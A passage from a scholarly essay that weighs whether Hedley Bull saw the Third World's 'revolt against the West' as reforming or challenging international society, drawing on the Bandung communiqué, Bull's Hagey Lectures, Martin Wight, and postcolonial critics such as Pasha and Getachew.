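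The reform reading is harder to support where Third World states used force. In 1971 Bull counted India's 1961 seizure of Goa and Portugal's other Indian territories as breaking the peace for a change that India considered just. India's defence minister, V. K. Krishna Menon, justified the invasion partly as a response to Portugal's aggression of 1510, which he said had continued as "permanent aggression". This is a strange argument, because it treats a 451-year-old conquest as an attack still in progress. But Menon evidently thought he needed an argument that fitted the Charter's rule allowing self-defence. Bull concluded that even revolutionaries were accommodating themselves to the "prevailing modalities of the system".

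Goa can support either side. Menon acknowledged the rule against aggression, but the rule does not restrain a government much if it can claim self-defence against a conquest four and a half centuries old. His appeal to the rule at least suggests that India wanted it to support the action, and a state that meant to abolish the rule would not have bothered.

### The Bandung communiqué

The Asian-African Conference at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955 is a good test of whether these governments wanted equal membership, because no Western government attended. Twenty-nine countries sent delegations, including China, India, Egypt, Japan, Turkey and the Gold Coast, which was still a British colony. They disagreed about a great deal. Turkey belonged to NATO, China was communist, and India was trying to stay out of both camps. If they had all wanted a different kind of international society, the final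 communiqué was an obvious place to say so.

What they produced was largely a restatement of the UN Charter. The communiqué ends with ten principles for relations among states, and the first is respect for fundamental human rights and for the "purposes and principles" of the Charter. The rest include:

- respect for the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all nations;
- the equality of all races and of all nations, large and small;
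- non-intervention in the internal affairs of other countries;
- refraining from aggression and settling disputes peacefully;
- respect for justice and international obligations.

Between them, these cover all of Bull's elementary goals of order among states.

Many of the delegates' complaints were about being left out. They wanted the United Nations to admit more of the countries represented at Bandung, such as Japan, Ceylon and Libya, and they thought Asia and Africa were underrepresented on the Security Council. They did not ask to abolish the Council or the veto. They also wanted the World Bank to direct more of its resources to their region and supported a new UN development fund.

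China was in the oddest position, because Zhou Enlai, who led the delegation from Beijing, was endorsing the United Nations Charter while the government in Taiwan still held China's seat at the organisation.

The delegates condemned colonialism "in all its manifestations" as an evil that should end quickly, and they said that subjecting peoples to foreign rule was contrary to the Charter. The wording was a compromise between Ceylon's prime minister, John Kotelawala, who had wanted the conference to treat Soviet rule in eastern Europe as colonialism too, and others who did not want to name the Soviet Union.

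Even the passages on culture fit the reform reading. The delegates said that colonial rule had suppressed their national cultures and that they wanted to renew their old contacts with each other. But they denied any rivalry with other civilisations and presented their cultural aims as part of wider world co-operation, which a Western diplomat could have accepted.

The communiqué is less clear on human rights. The delegates fully supported the human rights principles in the UN Charter, but they only "took note" of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the much more detailed list adopted by the General Assembly in 1948. They also listed human rights alongside non-intervention without saying what should happen if a government abused its own people. In this respect they were quite conventional members of the society of states. Governments had mostly kept quiet about such cases before 1955,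 and most of those at Bandung apparently expected to go on doing so, except where race was concerned.

The communiqué is strong evidence of what Asian governments wanted in 1955, but weaker evidence about the revolt as a whole. Only six of the delegations came from Africa, where most countries were still colonies. The delegates also knew that Washington and London were watching. When President Sukarno of Indonesia opened the conference, he reminded his audience that it was the anniversary of Paul Revere's ride in the American Revolution. The conference took place almost twenty years before the economic confrontation of 1974, so the communiqué cannot establish what the same governments wanted by then.

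### The Hagey Lectures

Bull came closest to stating the reform reading himself in the Hagey Lectures, two lectures at the University of Waterloo in Ontario that he published in 1984 as *Justice in International Relations*. Hoffmann's *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986) dates them to 12 and 13 October 1983.

Bull took the Third World's demands as a sign that power had spread since 1945, which he welcomed, but he saw that some kinds of equality would be harder to win than others. As Maione de Souza reads the lectures, the biggest obstacle was perhaps the distribution of power, including nuclear weapons. A great power loses much more by giving up a military advantage than by recognising a small state as its legal equal.

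Bull argued that whatever rights states or nations have are "subject to and limited by the rights of the international community". He thought people might once have made a case that sovereign rights were natural or inherent, but that nobody could accept such a doctrine now. If a state has its rights by nature, other states cannot attach conditions to them, whereas if those rights come from the rules of a society, its members can change them by agreeing to change the rules.

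This limited the new states as much as the old ones. Bull had noted in 1979 that Third World governments tended to define their sovereignty in absolute terms just when Western countries were coming to see it as qualified. He also pointed out that many governments that demanded equality between black and white did not respect ethnic minorities in their own countries. If the Hagey Lectures are a case for reform, they argue for more change than most of the reformers wanted.

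Bull's doctrine that sovereign rights derive from the rules of international society is also hard to reconcile with his view that China, Egypt and Persia were sovereign before Europeans admitted them to that society. It is not obvious what rights a state had while it was outside. Bull could perhaps have answered that Europeans had ignored older and wider rules among peoples than their own. Third World governments that spoke of "re-admission" seem to have had something like this in mind.

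The lectures also gave individual people a larger place than Bull had given them before. He said that questions of justice in international society, which until recently had been about states, were now also about individuals in "an imagined community of mankind". He saw a growing "cosmopolitan moral awareness", meaning that people had become better able to empathise with others who were far away or culturally unlike them. He thought this was a major change, even though governments were not doing enough about it. But he warned against acting as if a cosmopolitan society already existed, because it was still only an ideal.

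In the meantime, Bull wanted states to seek as wide a consensus as they could and to act as "local agents of a world common good". He defined this common good as the interest of the human species in maintaining itself, which differs from the sum of states' interests. Two rival governments might each gain from building more nuclear weapons, for example, while the species as a whole became less safe. Bull added that states are "notoriously self-serving" and that others are right to be suspicious when they claim to act for everyone.

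In 1971 Bull had been much more sceptical of the idea of a world common good. He called notions of it "inchoate" and mocked the self-appointed spokesmen of "spaceship earth". He also said that anyone looking for the common good would have to look chiefly to the views of states, which were bound to distort it. In 1983 he still believed that states would distort it, but he now thought they should try to serve it anyway.

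Bull's emphasis on consensus had not changed since 1971, and by 1982 he thought there was a world consensus against white supremacism. In an essay on South Africa, which Hoffmann quotes, he wrote that no other abuse of human rights had provoked a consensus like it. He thought people should still protest against other abuses, but that the international community could not yet unite on any other basis. This is consistent with his earlier objection to military intervention in southern Africa, since governments can agree that apartheid is wrong without agreeing to invade.

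Bull's overall verdict in the lectures was favourable. He thought the changes the Third World had brought about were, "at least in their broad direction", a "forward movement in human affairs" and a step towards greater justice. This is warmer than the end of the 1984 essay, where he says only that the revolt had "a measure of success", which he could have said without welcoming it.

### A culture wide enough for everyone

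Some years earlier, Bull had also suggested how the reform reading might be extended to culture. Near the end of *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he discusses the "cosmopolitan culture" on which he thought international society depended. Maione de Souza describes it as the culture of "modernity", that of the dominant Western powers. Bull admits that this culture is "weighted in favour of the dominant cultures of the West" and says that it "may need to absorb non-Western elements to a much greater degree" to be truly universal and support a universal society. Acharya (2012) opens a chapter in *Dissent and Diversity in the Global Order* with this passage.

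If that is right, peoples who reassert their own traditions might be supplying something international society needs. Its rules would be safer if they drew on Islamic, Hindu or African ideas as well as European ones, because more people would recognise the rules as their own. Mustapha Kamal Pasha objects that Bull's whole account starts from the West, and the word "absorb" does suggest that non-Western cultures will be added to something whose basic shape is already fixed.

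Bull did not say which elements he had in mind or how anyone would absorb them. He also wrote the passage before the Iranian revolution of 1979. The passage shows that he saw a way for cultural liberation to strengthen international society, but not that he thought this was happening. In 1984 he was clearly less sure.

But the reform reading does not require a common culture. Maione de Souza argues that Bull, unlike Martin Wight and the historian Herbert Butterfield, saw international society as more "functional" than "cultural". States with little in common can still find embassies and treaties useful. On this view, new members have to be persuaded that they too have an interest in order, and older members can do this by meeting some of their demands for justice.

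### Whether Bull grew more radical

Scholars disagree about how far the Hagey Lectures departed from Bull's earlier views. Much of the debate uses a distinction he introduced in the 1960s between pluralist and solidarist international societies. In a pluralist society, states agree only on minimum purposes, chiefly to recognise each other's sovereignty and not to intervene in each other's affairs. In a solidarist one, they agree on enough to enforce the law together, and individuals count as members with rights of their own. Bull found the pluralist view in the early twentieth-century jurist Lassa Oppenheim and the solidarist view in the seventeenth-century writer Hugo Grotius. In 1966 Bull leaned towards Oppenheim's view. He warned that if states proclaimed a right to intervene against wrongdoing without agreeing on when to use it, some of them would use it as a pretext.

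As another baseline, Bull's 1971 paper describes three attitudes to order and justice. The conservative puts order first. The revolutionary puts justice first and expects a better order to follow. The liberal is reluctant to accept that the two must conflict and thinks, for example, that ending apartheid is the best way to bring black African states into the system of "peace and security". Bull criticised the liberal for tending to "shy away" from recognising that some just changes can come only through violence.

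Andrew Linklater thinks Bull moved towards something very like this liberal view in his later work. According to Maione de Souza, Linklater wrote in 1990 that the English School's earlier work had stressed the tension between order and justice, while in its latest statement justice was essential to global stability. Wight had already said in the 1960s that, because of decolonisation, order now required justice. The reasoning is partly practical, since an order that former colonies consider unjust will have few willing supporters once they make up most of international society. Linklater left open whether Bull had retreated from his earlier philosophical scepticism.

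J. D. B. Miller, who edited a volume on Bull with R. J. Vincent, wrote that in some respects Bull "grew more radical in opinion as he grew older". Vincent placed Bull's early writing near the pluralist end of the tradition and his work on the expansion of international society nearer the solidarist end. Williams is more guarded in *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*, referring to solidarist strands that "many see" in Bull's last works.

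Nicholas Wheeler and Tim Dunne go further in one way, arguing that Bull's work as a whole was solidarist because the well-being of individuals was always his ultimate moral standard, even if he said so more openly later on. They also see a weakness in his reliance on states to look after individuals. States tend to notice suffering when a government collapses or becomes murderous, but they pay much less attention to people who are simply poor. Wheeler and Dunne add that Bull considered collective security and humanitarian intervention, two of solidarism's main projects, premature in the early 1980s.

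Other evidence suggests that the change was less abrupt than Miller's remark implies. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) argues that *The Anarchical Society* already had the potential for the wider vision that readers usually find in the Hagey Lectures, and the passage on cosmopolitan culture supports this. Hoffmann sees an increasing emphasis on ethics in Bull's last years, but he also quotes Bull's first book, *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), as saying that moral judgements should never be "overridden or sacrificed". Hoffmann adds that Bull thought the universal promotion of human rights could be "subversive of coexistence", because states did not agree on what those rights were.

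Ayson's *Order Through Justice?* (2012) presents a more cautious Bull, who attacked orthodox opinion but did not portray himself as a radical. He told Western societies to be ready for large changes, many of which he thought were the result of historical accident, but he was not always happy to see the old arrangements collapse. A change was not necessarily for the better just because shifts in power and opinion required the West to accommodate it.

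Ayson's distinction matters for the reform reading because much of the evidence that Bull was more radical could instead be evidence of prudence. A cautious conservative could also say that order now requires justice, and mean only that the West should make concessions before it has to. But prudence does not explain why Bull, in the Hagey Lectures, called the changes a step towards greater justice, which is a judgement about their worth. Some of the essays Ayson cites date from between 1960 and 1974, so part of the disagreement may come from reading work from different periods of Bull's career. The safest conclusion is probably Maione de Souza's, that Bull moved towards the solidarist side but kept "a strong dose of scepticism".

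But Bull thought the revolt was more than a reform. He was planning a companion to *The Expansion of International Society*, titled *The Revolt against the West*. Watson recalled that it would show the peoples of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania rejecting the West's political, administrative, economic and cultural standards. The new states had accepted the general structure of international society, but in most other respects, Watson wrote, the Third World seemed to Bull "determined to reject Europe".

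## The case that the revolt challenged international society

Those who argue that the revolt challenged international society believe it damaged states' common rules, or the values that make states willing to follow them. If Watson's phrase about rejecting Europe meant only rejecting European schools, dress and economic advice, the revolt did little harm to the society of states, because a government can reject all of these and still keep its embassies open and its treaties in force.

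Bull raised this possibility in his 1984 essay "The Revolt against the West". Despite the title, the essay nearly always refers to a revolt against Western dominance, which is a narrower target. The difference becomes important when he discusses cultural liberation. He says many observers had seen a revolt against Western dominance in the name of Western values, but the religious and ethnic revivals raised the question of whether it was really a revolt against "Western values as such".

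Hall (2012) points out in *Dilemmas of Decline* that Bull, in *The Anarchical Society*, treated a consensus about common interests and values as the foundation of common rules. If Bull was right, the revolt could weaken international society without anyone intending it to. Governments would still exchange ambassadors, but they would have fewer shared reasons to appeal to in a dispute, and the rules would depend more on whoever was strong enough to enforce them.

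### Speaking as suppliants

Bull's main argument for seeing the revolt as a challenge to international society is that Third World leaders became freer to set Western values aside, or at least to interpret them differently, as their countries grew stronger. At first, he argues, they "spoke as suppliants" and had to quote charters that Western powers had mostly written.

Ho Chi Minh is an example. When he declared Vietnam independent in September 1945, he first quoted the American Declaration of Independence and then the French declaration of rights. He wanted American support against the return of French rule and wrote to President Truman to ask for it. He had also been a communist since 1920, and the speech was weak evidence that he shared Thomas Jefferson's view of government.

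Leaders' quotations from the charters are weak evidence that they believed in them, because a leader who cared nothing for the charters but needed Western help would have quoted them too. The quotations alone therefore cannot support the reform reading. Bull says only that the first four struggles were "ostensibly" in the name of Western values.

The argument about suppliants removes one reason to think that Third World leaders believed their early professions, but it gives no reason to think that they were insincere. What they did when they had no Western audience to persuade would be better evidence. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability and gave every adult the vote. Britain had already left and was not demanding either, so India's leaders presumably wanted equal rights for their own reasons. In Ghana, by contrast, Nkrumah had demanded democratic rights from Britain but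 made the country a one-party state in 1964. Such evidence can distinguish some governments from others, which the argument about suppliants cannot do.

In the 1970s, Third World leaders who no longer needed Western approval still had other audiences. Their delegates' denunciations of the West at the United Nations were also heard by other Third World delegations, the Soviet bloc and people at home, some of whom expected defiance. Hall reports that Watson thought the weaker states' rhetoric against the strong was often "an alibi or cover-story" for doing what the strong wanted. If so, the defiant speeches of the 1970s may have been no more sincere than the deferential ones of the 1940s.

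The revolt's leaders had also changed. Gandhi, Nehru and Jinnah had all trained as barristers in London, so it is not surprising that they argued from rights. The clerics who took power in Iran in 1979 had a different education and had never argued mainly in those terms. This change makes it more plausible that the revolt challenged international society, because the first leaders may have sincerely held Western values that most of their people did not share. This difference would then have become visible as politics drew in more of the population.

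Bull's phrase "or at all events" raises a further difficulty because it joins two different kinds of disagreement. Governments that disagree about whether the right to work matters as much as the right to vote still accept that people have rights, and they can negotiate a text. A government that rejects the whole idea of individual rights does not share that basis for negotiation. Bull does not say how common each kind was. The UN resolutions he cites are about sovereignty, self-determination and rights, so they belong to the milder kind. Of his examples, only the cultural revivals might belong to the other.

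### Which Western values

Bull heavily qualified his question. He warned that Western values vary and change. For some Third World peoples after 1945, "the West" had meant the French Fourth Republic, which fought to keep Indochina and Algeria, or the Dutch government that fought to recover Indonesia. For others it meant the dictatorships in Spain and Portugal, and an Angolan who rejected Western values in 1960 might have been thinking of Portugal's secret police. It could also mean a South African government that was strengthening the barriers between races.

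Bull thought that Western attitudes to colonial rule, racial equality and the claims of the poor had also been transformed during the few decades of the revolt. In 1919 Japan proposed the principle of racial equality, and the American president, who was chairing the meeting, declared that the proposal had failed even though a majority had voted for it. By 1984 people in the West commonly regarded racial equality as one of their own principles. The revolt had helped bring this about, so it is odd to measure the rebels' loyalty to the West by a standard that the West had only recently accepted, partly under pressure from them.

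Bull added that Western peoples did not always live up to these values, which were at most a statement of their ideals. Critics of the Third World often compared its practice with Western principles, but any government would fall short by that standard. A fair comparison would be with Western practice.

He also noted that even the fifth struggle, for cultural autonomy, could be seen as appealing to a Western value, or at least to one that Western countries now supported. Their governments had signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, under which all peoples may freely pursue their cultural development.

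This last qualification is weaker than it seems, because governments can agree on a right to cultural autonomy and still disagree on nearly everything else. The right protects whatever a culture contains. Two governments might agree, for example, that every people may live by its own traditions, when one people's tradition gives women no say in public life. The governments would still disagree about the equality of women, and the principle they share would prevent either from doing much about it.

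Despite these qualifications, Bull writes that as Asian and African peoples became more prominent, it had become clear that their values differed more from those of Western societies than people had assumed in the early years of decolonisation. His qualifications narrow the gap and spread the blame for it, but he did not think they closed it.

### Soft law

Bull also worried about international law. By the 1960s Third World states had enough votes to pass resolutions in the General Assembly over Western opposition. Most of these resolutions are recommendations, and a government that votes against one has no legal duty to obey it. But the majority wanted them to have some authority, and lawyers began to speak of "soft law", meaning standards that are not binding like treaties but that states are still expected to take seriously.

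Suppose a hundred poor states vote for a text that lets any government decide how much to pay for foreign property it seizes, and the twenty states whose companies own most of that property vote against it. Under the older rules, the text does not change the legal position of those twenty states. If the text counts as soft law, both sides can claim legal support, and lawyers can no longer say with much confidence what a government owes. Governments may then get used to treating legal texts as statements of what others want.

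Bull worried that international law was becoming what the nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin had called "positive international morality", a set of opinions that nations generally hold about how they should behave. States disagreed about the rules and then tried "to paper over" the disagreement with soft law. Austin had classed all international law this way because he thought that law in the proper sense was the command of a sovereign who could punish disobedience, and states have no sovereign above them. Bull did not accept that international law had never been more than this.

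Bull cautiously wrote that "it is possible to argue" that all this had debased the integrity of international law and reduced the part it actually played. But he said nobody could doubt that Third World majorities had changed the legal and moral climate in ways that helped the challenge to Western dominance.

The worry is serious for the reform reading because it concerns an institution of international society, not only the opinions of its members. But the essay contains little evidence for it. Bull does not name a rule that states had once obeyed and now ignored. He also does not hold the new majorities solely responsible, and he acknowledges that the Western powers had earlier been able to use the United Nations for their own purposes.

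### Wight and the revisionist powers

Bull took up these questions after the British had long argued about the end of empire. In *The revolt against the west*, Hall (2011) disputes the suggestion that British intellectuals were indifferent to it, and finds that it deeply worried many students of international relations. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough predicted in 1964 that later historians would consider no twentieth-century theme more important than the revolt against the West.

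Some of the worry was little more than contempt. Hugh Seton-Watson, a historian of eastern Europe, wrote in 1960 that Europeans were giving way in Asia and Africa to "the goat, the monkey and the jungle". Charles Carrington, who held a chair in Commonwealth relations, blamed the doctrine of self-determination for filling the world with states too weak to contribute much except nuisance. Herbert Butterfield was calmer. He compared the revolt to the Irish peasantry's revolt against British rule and suggested that Europeans who resented it should imagine having been born Arabs or Indians. On the left, the sociologist Peter Worsley agreed that the new states were bringing different values into world politics, including new ideas of internationalism, but he was delighted.

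Martin Wight made the most considered case for alarm. In 1956, the year after the Bandung conference, he argued that the United Nations was the scene of a struggle like the one E. H. Carr had described in the Europe of the 1930s. Carr had divided the powers into "haves", such as Britain and France, and "have-nots", such as Germany, Italy and Japan, which wanted to revise the existing settlement. Wight still counted Britain and France among the "haves", but his "have-nots" were the states that had met at Bandung and their nationalist allies in the remaining colonies.

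Wight thought the two groups of "have-nots" resembled each other in more than their demands. In his view, the Bandung states also tended to be authoritarian, except for India and one or two others. They shared a "state of mind" made up of resentment, a sense of inferiority and self-pity. He doubted that economic inequality was their real motive and thought they wanted redress for the injustices of history. In his lectures he called the Bandung powers a "Mazzinian revolutionary league", after the Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini, who had tried to organise national risings across Europe. He said they had made the United Nations "a kind of Holy Alliance in reverse", a reference to the league of monarchs that became notorious for opposing revolutions.

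Wight also anticipated Bull's argument about rhetoric. He noted that the Bandung states spoke of equality, liberty and self-determination, but thought it a mistake to assume the words meant the same to people with a different history and religion. He added that Hitler had used such language too. Bull, somewhat more charitably, thought Third World leaders chose Western terms because their states were weak, whereas Wight thought they might use the terms sincerely and still mean something else by them. That difference in meaning could persist even after the states grew stronger.

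Wight's argument is poor as a comparison of how states behaved. The revisionist powers of the 1930s were dangerous because they conquered their neighbours. The Bandung states asked for votes, aid and an end to colonial rule, and they had just promised in writing to refrain from aggression. Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt in the same year that Wight's article appeared. Some of the governments at Bandung later used force. China and India fought a border war in 1962, and Indonesia began an armed campaign against Malaysia in 1963. But none of them tried, or had the means, to overturn the world's distribution of power by conquest.

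Wight had a better argument in "Brutus in Foreign Policy" (1960), an essay about Anthony Eden, the prime minister who had ordered the attack on Egypt. He thought Eden had used unscrupulous means to defend standards worth defending. He wrote that a crisis in which the idea of international obligation dissolves is more fundamental than a threat to the balance of power. He blamed the doctrine that a state is legitimate only if it expresses the popular will. People who believe this can excuse broken treaties, seized property and even assassination if the victim is a colonial power. Wight complained that the United Nations consistently refused to condemn breaches of agreements.

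He dated this crisis from 1776, so by his own account the doctrine that was dissolving obligation began in the American Revolution, and Asians and Africans were taking a Western value further than he thought safe. Bull's question about "Western values as such" leaves out the possibility that a revolt could be faithful to Western values and still endanger the society of states.

Bull commented on Wight's comparison in a 1976 lecture in Wight's memory, which Bell and Thatcher reprint. He said that Wight was sometimes insensitive about non-Western peoples and their aspirations, and gave the comparison with the powers of the 1930s as an example. But he also thought Wight had a basic doubt about whether most non-Western states had really been "incorporated" in international society, and he refused to "leap to the conclusion" that Wight was wrong about that.

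### Kedourie and Bozeman

Two contributors to the 1984 volume were more pessimistic than its editors. A review in Chronicles, an American conservative magazine, quotes both with approval. The reviewer plainly shared their politics and may have chosen their fiercest lines.

Elie Kedourie was a historian of the Middle East who grew up in Baghdad and taught at the London School of Economics. The National Interest's *Remembering Elie Kedourie* describes a writer who recorded cruelty in such detail that strong rule, by a local dictator or an imperial power, seemed the only remedy for anarchy. In the 1984 volume he wrote of a "new international disorder" in which power is checked "neither by law nor by scruple". He thought that upsetting every existing arrangement and making national self-determination the overriding aim of politics was "a recipe for perpetual war".

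In a province where 60 per cent of the people belong to one nation and 40 per cent to another, for example, the larger group can claim a right to leave its state. The smaller group can then claim the same right against the new state, and may have a minority of its own. The principle of self-determination sets no limit on such claims, and a government is likely to fight each one.

But hardly any government made self-determination its overriding aim. African states agreed in 1964 to keep their colonial borders, and when Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, only four of them recognised it. Bangladesh seceded from Pakistan in 1971 with the help of an Indian invasion, but such successes were rare. Third World governments mostly claimed self-determination for colonies and refused it to their own minorities. This was inconsistent and often cruel, but it limited the disorder that Kedourie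 feared.

Kedourie had argued elsewhere that nationalism was a doctrine Europeans invented in the early nineteenth century, so he too was describing what a European idea had done to the rest of the world. Adda Bozeman, who taught at Sarah Lawrence College in New York, instead attacked the assumption that Western ideals of law and organisation could unite the world. She made this argument in *The Future of Law in a Multicultural World* (Bozeman, 2015), first published in 1971, which considers the Islamic Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, China and the parts of Asia under Indian influence. In the 1984 volume she credited the West with inventing "progress and reform", and traced Western intellectuals' sympathy for the West's enemies to a guilt that came from Christian conscience.

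If Bozeman is right, the challenge to international society predates the revolt, because international law had never rested on shared beliefs outside the West and Western power had hidden this. The reviewer in Chronicles found support for this view in the volume's chapter on the Ottoman Empire, where Thomas Naff describes how the Ottomans gradually accepted European diplomatic practice while their values and outlook stayed largely the same.

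Naff's evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If the Ottomans could keep embassies and sign treaties without becoming European in outlook, then states can share institutions without sharing much else. The political scientist Christian Reus-Smit goes further in *International Law and the Mediation of Culture* (2014). He argues that law also shapes how cultures deal with each other, and cites the negotiation of the two human rights covenants of 1966. States with very different traditions argued over the contents as legal equals in a forum that all of them recognised, without needing a shared culture first.

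According to the review, Bull and Watson conceded that Kedourie had a point but rejected his conclusion. They maintained that international society still existed and that a "cosmopolitan culture of modernity" was forming. They also accepted that the older society had presupposed a Latin and Christian culture, from which its rules derived. They disagreed with the pessimists about whether anything could replace that culture. The disagreement is hard to settle because Bull and Watson were appealing to a new culture that did not yet fully exist.

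### What Bull himself held

Bull gave a different answer for each of three questions: whether the revolt challenged the West, whether it challenged Western values, and whether it challenged the society of states. Much of the confusion about his view comes from treating the three as one target.

Bull thought that the revolt challenged Western dominance, and he did not regret it. Hall contrasts him with Wight, who regarded decolonisation as a misfortune. Bull thought it inevitable and considered the nation-state the natural end of all empires. He made fun of the "Commonwealth myth", the idea that Britain had always meant its empire to become an association of free nations, and said that it dulled the "sense of historical defeat". In the 1984 essay he admitted that theorists of dependence had grounds for saying that the West still dominated, but he credited the revolt with some success. In the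 Hagey Lectures he counted the change as a gain for justice.

Bull was less comfortable about Western values. Watson recalled that he was "uneasy" about the newly independent states' attitudes to Western standards such as human rights, democracy and the position of women, which Bull personally favoured. He believed that the gap in values was real and that Western weakness was exposing it. But he never said that the revolt as a whole had turned against Western values. He raised that only as a question about one of the five struggles, and he gave reasons to doubt it, so treating it as his conclusion overstates his alarm.

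Bull did not think the revolt was aimed at the society of states itself. The peoples in revolt had used the state as their main instrument, and few governments were keener on sovereignty than the new ones. Their talk of "re-admission" is consistent with this, since governments that ask to rejoin a society do not want to abolish it.

Bull even saw the society of states as a remedy for the gap in values. In a late-1970s essay on the state's "positive role", which Hall discusses, he observed that Westerners who wanted to abolish the barriers between states tended to assume that their own way of life would then prevail everywhere. He suggested that they might think differently if they felt as vulnerable to other people's customs as non-Western societies had felt to theirs. He wanted a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement, between Western values and the "very different values and institutions"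 of other parts of the world. Sovereign states suited this because each could live by its own values at home.

Judging by his writings, Bull was closer to the reform reading than to the challenge reading, but he had a serious reservation about values that he never resolved. The difficulty is how much agreement he thought a society of states requires. If its rules rest on a consensus about values, as he suggested in 1977, a widening gap in values should eventually weaken the rules, whatever the new states intend. His worry about soft law suggests that he thought this might have begun. A *modus vivendi* needs much less agreement, perhaps only that governments want to survive and prefer to know what their neighbours will do. Bull held both ideas within a few years of each other and did not say which he would give up if they conflicted.

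## The case that Bull's question is badly framed

Supporters of both readings assume that the society of states had settled rules, and disagree about whether the revolt kept those rules or damaged them. Several later scholars think this assumption is wrong. In their view, the order was colonial from the start, and the peoples who rebelled were already inside it and wanted to rebuild it. These scholars are mostly criticizing *The Anarchical Society* or the English School, so some of their criticisms fit the 1984 essay better than others.

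### Whose order

Mustapha Kamal Pasha makes the most direct criticism in his 2017 chapter "Decolonizing the Anarchical Society". Adam Humphreys, who co-edited the book containing it, explains the argument in *Bull's Political Vision*. Bull classed the Third World's demands as demands for justice and, because he put order first, looked for ways to accommodate them within the existing society of states. His 1977 list of these demands was generous: the end of colonialism and white supremacist governments, the redistribution of wealth, and an end to poor countries' dependence on rich ones.

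Pasha replies that these demands were also about order. Former colonies could not be content with an order that preserved the institutions through which Europeans had ruled them. According to notes on "Decolonizing the Anarchical Society" that a reader posted online in 2021, he adds that putting order first favours the states that created it, and that admitting the colonies extended a European order without changing it.

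Bull's treatment of South Africa shows what Pasha means. Bull argued that those who wanted to intervene against apartheid were the ones breaking the peace, which counts white rule as the existing order and its opponents as the disturbance. But in 1955 South African police began moving black families out of Sophiatown, a suburb of Johannesburg where some of them owned their homes. These families did not have reasonably secure possession, which is one of Bull's own elementary goals of order.

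Bull had the concepts to say this himself. In 1977 he distinguished international order, which is order among states, from world order, which is order among human beings as a whole, and he gave world order moral priority. He could have said that apartheid South Africa was compatible with international order but an affront to world order. When he wrote about the revolt, though, he nearly always asked how it affected order among states.

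Bull was more candid about injustice than Pasha allows. *Globalizing the international* (Burles, 2023) quotes Pasha's claim that through Bull's definitions "ownership of certain unsavoury features of the Western past can be evaded". This is unfair to Bull's 1984 essay, which describes the bombardment threat behind the Treaty of Nanking and the joint humiliation of China. The criticism is fairer when applied to the volume in which the essay appeared. Tim Dunne and Christian Reus-Smit acknowledged the violence of imperialism in the successor they edited, *The Globalization of International Society* (2017). Tomoko Akami, a historian who reviewed their book in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room*, calls the absence of that violence from the 1984 volume its "fatal omission".

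The claim that inclusion altered nothing is too strong. Bull named three rules in force in 1900 that served Western dominance, and states have since formally abandoned all three. The UN Charter forbids aggressive war, the Vienna Convention of 1969 voids treaties obtained by force, and peoples now have a right to determine their political status. Mellish's *An English School Analysis of Colonialism* even describes the UN's 1960 declaration on colonial independence as creating a new, post-colonial sovereignty.

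Pasha's claim is better as a description of who manages international affairs. One of the institutions Bull listed, the managerial role of the great powers, has changed much less than the law has. The five states that took permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945 still hold them, with their vetoes, and none is from Africa or Latin America.

Humphreys defends Bull differently, arguing that his judgements were provisional. Bull kept attaching phrases like "the present time" to them, so readers can keep his concepts and revise his conclusions. This defence is of limited help against Pasha, who objects to one of the concepts. Reus-Smit has a similar complaint about human rights. Bull classed them as a matter of justice for individuals, but a colonial subject who claims the right to vote is also disputing Britain's right to govern her. The distinction between order and justice is useful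 for asking how much a just change would reduce stability. But Pasha is right that it works badly for sorting demands, since a demand as large as the end of empire belongs on both sides.

His argument is weaker if the reader's notes are right that he thinks Bull expected everyone to eventually accept Western liberal values. Bull valued sovereign states partly because they let peoples with different values live side by side.

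### Unequal members

Adom Getachew, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, disputes an earlier step in Bull's kind of history. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), she describes a standard account in which empire means alien rule. A foreign state governs a colony, which has no place in international society. Decolonisation then consists of removing the foreigners and admitting the new state. She finds this account in two 1960 books, by the Oxford philosopher John Plamenatz and the Harvard political scientist Rupert Emerson, who both attributed the end of alien rule to the spread of Western ideals. *The Expansion of International Society* resembles these books at least in its title.

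Getachew thinks that colonies and weak states always belonged to international society, but on bad terms, with heavy duties and few rights. She calls this "unequal integration". Her account begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian. Vitoria held that Native Americans could reason, so the law of nations bound them. He also held that their customs broke that law, so they came under it mainly as offenders, whom Spaniards could punish and reform.

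European lawyers used African rulers in much the same way in the nineteenth century. A treaty that hands over territory is invalid unless the signer has the legal capacity to sign it. The lawyers therefore recognised that capacity in African rulers, but only until they had signed their land away. Getachew quotes the legal historian Antony Anghie, who wrote that "the native is granted personality in order to be bound".

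Getachew's best case is the League of Nations, which both Liberia and Ethiopia joined. She argues that membership made them easier to dominate, though historians often treat it as an early widening of international society. Ethiopia joined in 1923, after promising to suppress slavery and accept limits on its arms imports. In 1935, as Italy prepared to invade, it told the League that Ethiopia had broken its promise about slavery and did not deserve a member's protection.

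A defender of Bull could say that the fault lay with Italy for breaking the rules and with the other members for failing to enforce them, not with the rules themselves. Italy had also tried to conquer Ethiopia in 1895–96, long before the League existed, so the conditions of membership gave Mussolini an argument for invading but were hardly his motive. Still, Ethiopia had been a member for twelve years when the invasion began, so for Ethiopians, at least, gaining admission was not the difficulty.

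Bull knew most of these facts, but his distinction between a system and a society leaves no clear place for a member with inferior rights, such as interwar Ethiopia. Dunne and Reus-Smit have dropped the distinction. Akami reads their book as a history in which political communities with different degrees of sovereignty have dealt with each other across regions since the late fifteenth century, in a hierarchy that has lasted. Bull's successors have in effect accepted Getachew's objection. But the objection does little to weaken the reform reading, because people with inferior membership can still ask for equal membership, as Japan did in the 1890s.

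### Worldmaking

Getachew's larger claim is that anticolonial leaders wanted more than equal membership. She studies a group of English-speaking black thinkers and politicians, including W. E. B. Du Bois, George Padmore, Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Eric Williams of Trinidad. The usual view is that they were nation-builders. Getachew says they were also engaged in "worldmaking", meaning changing international institutions so that stronger states could not dominate new ones.

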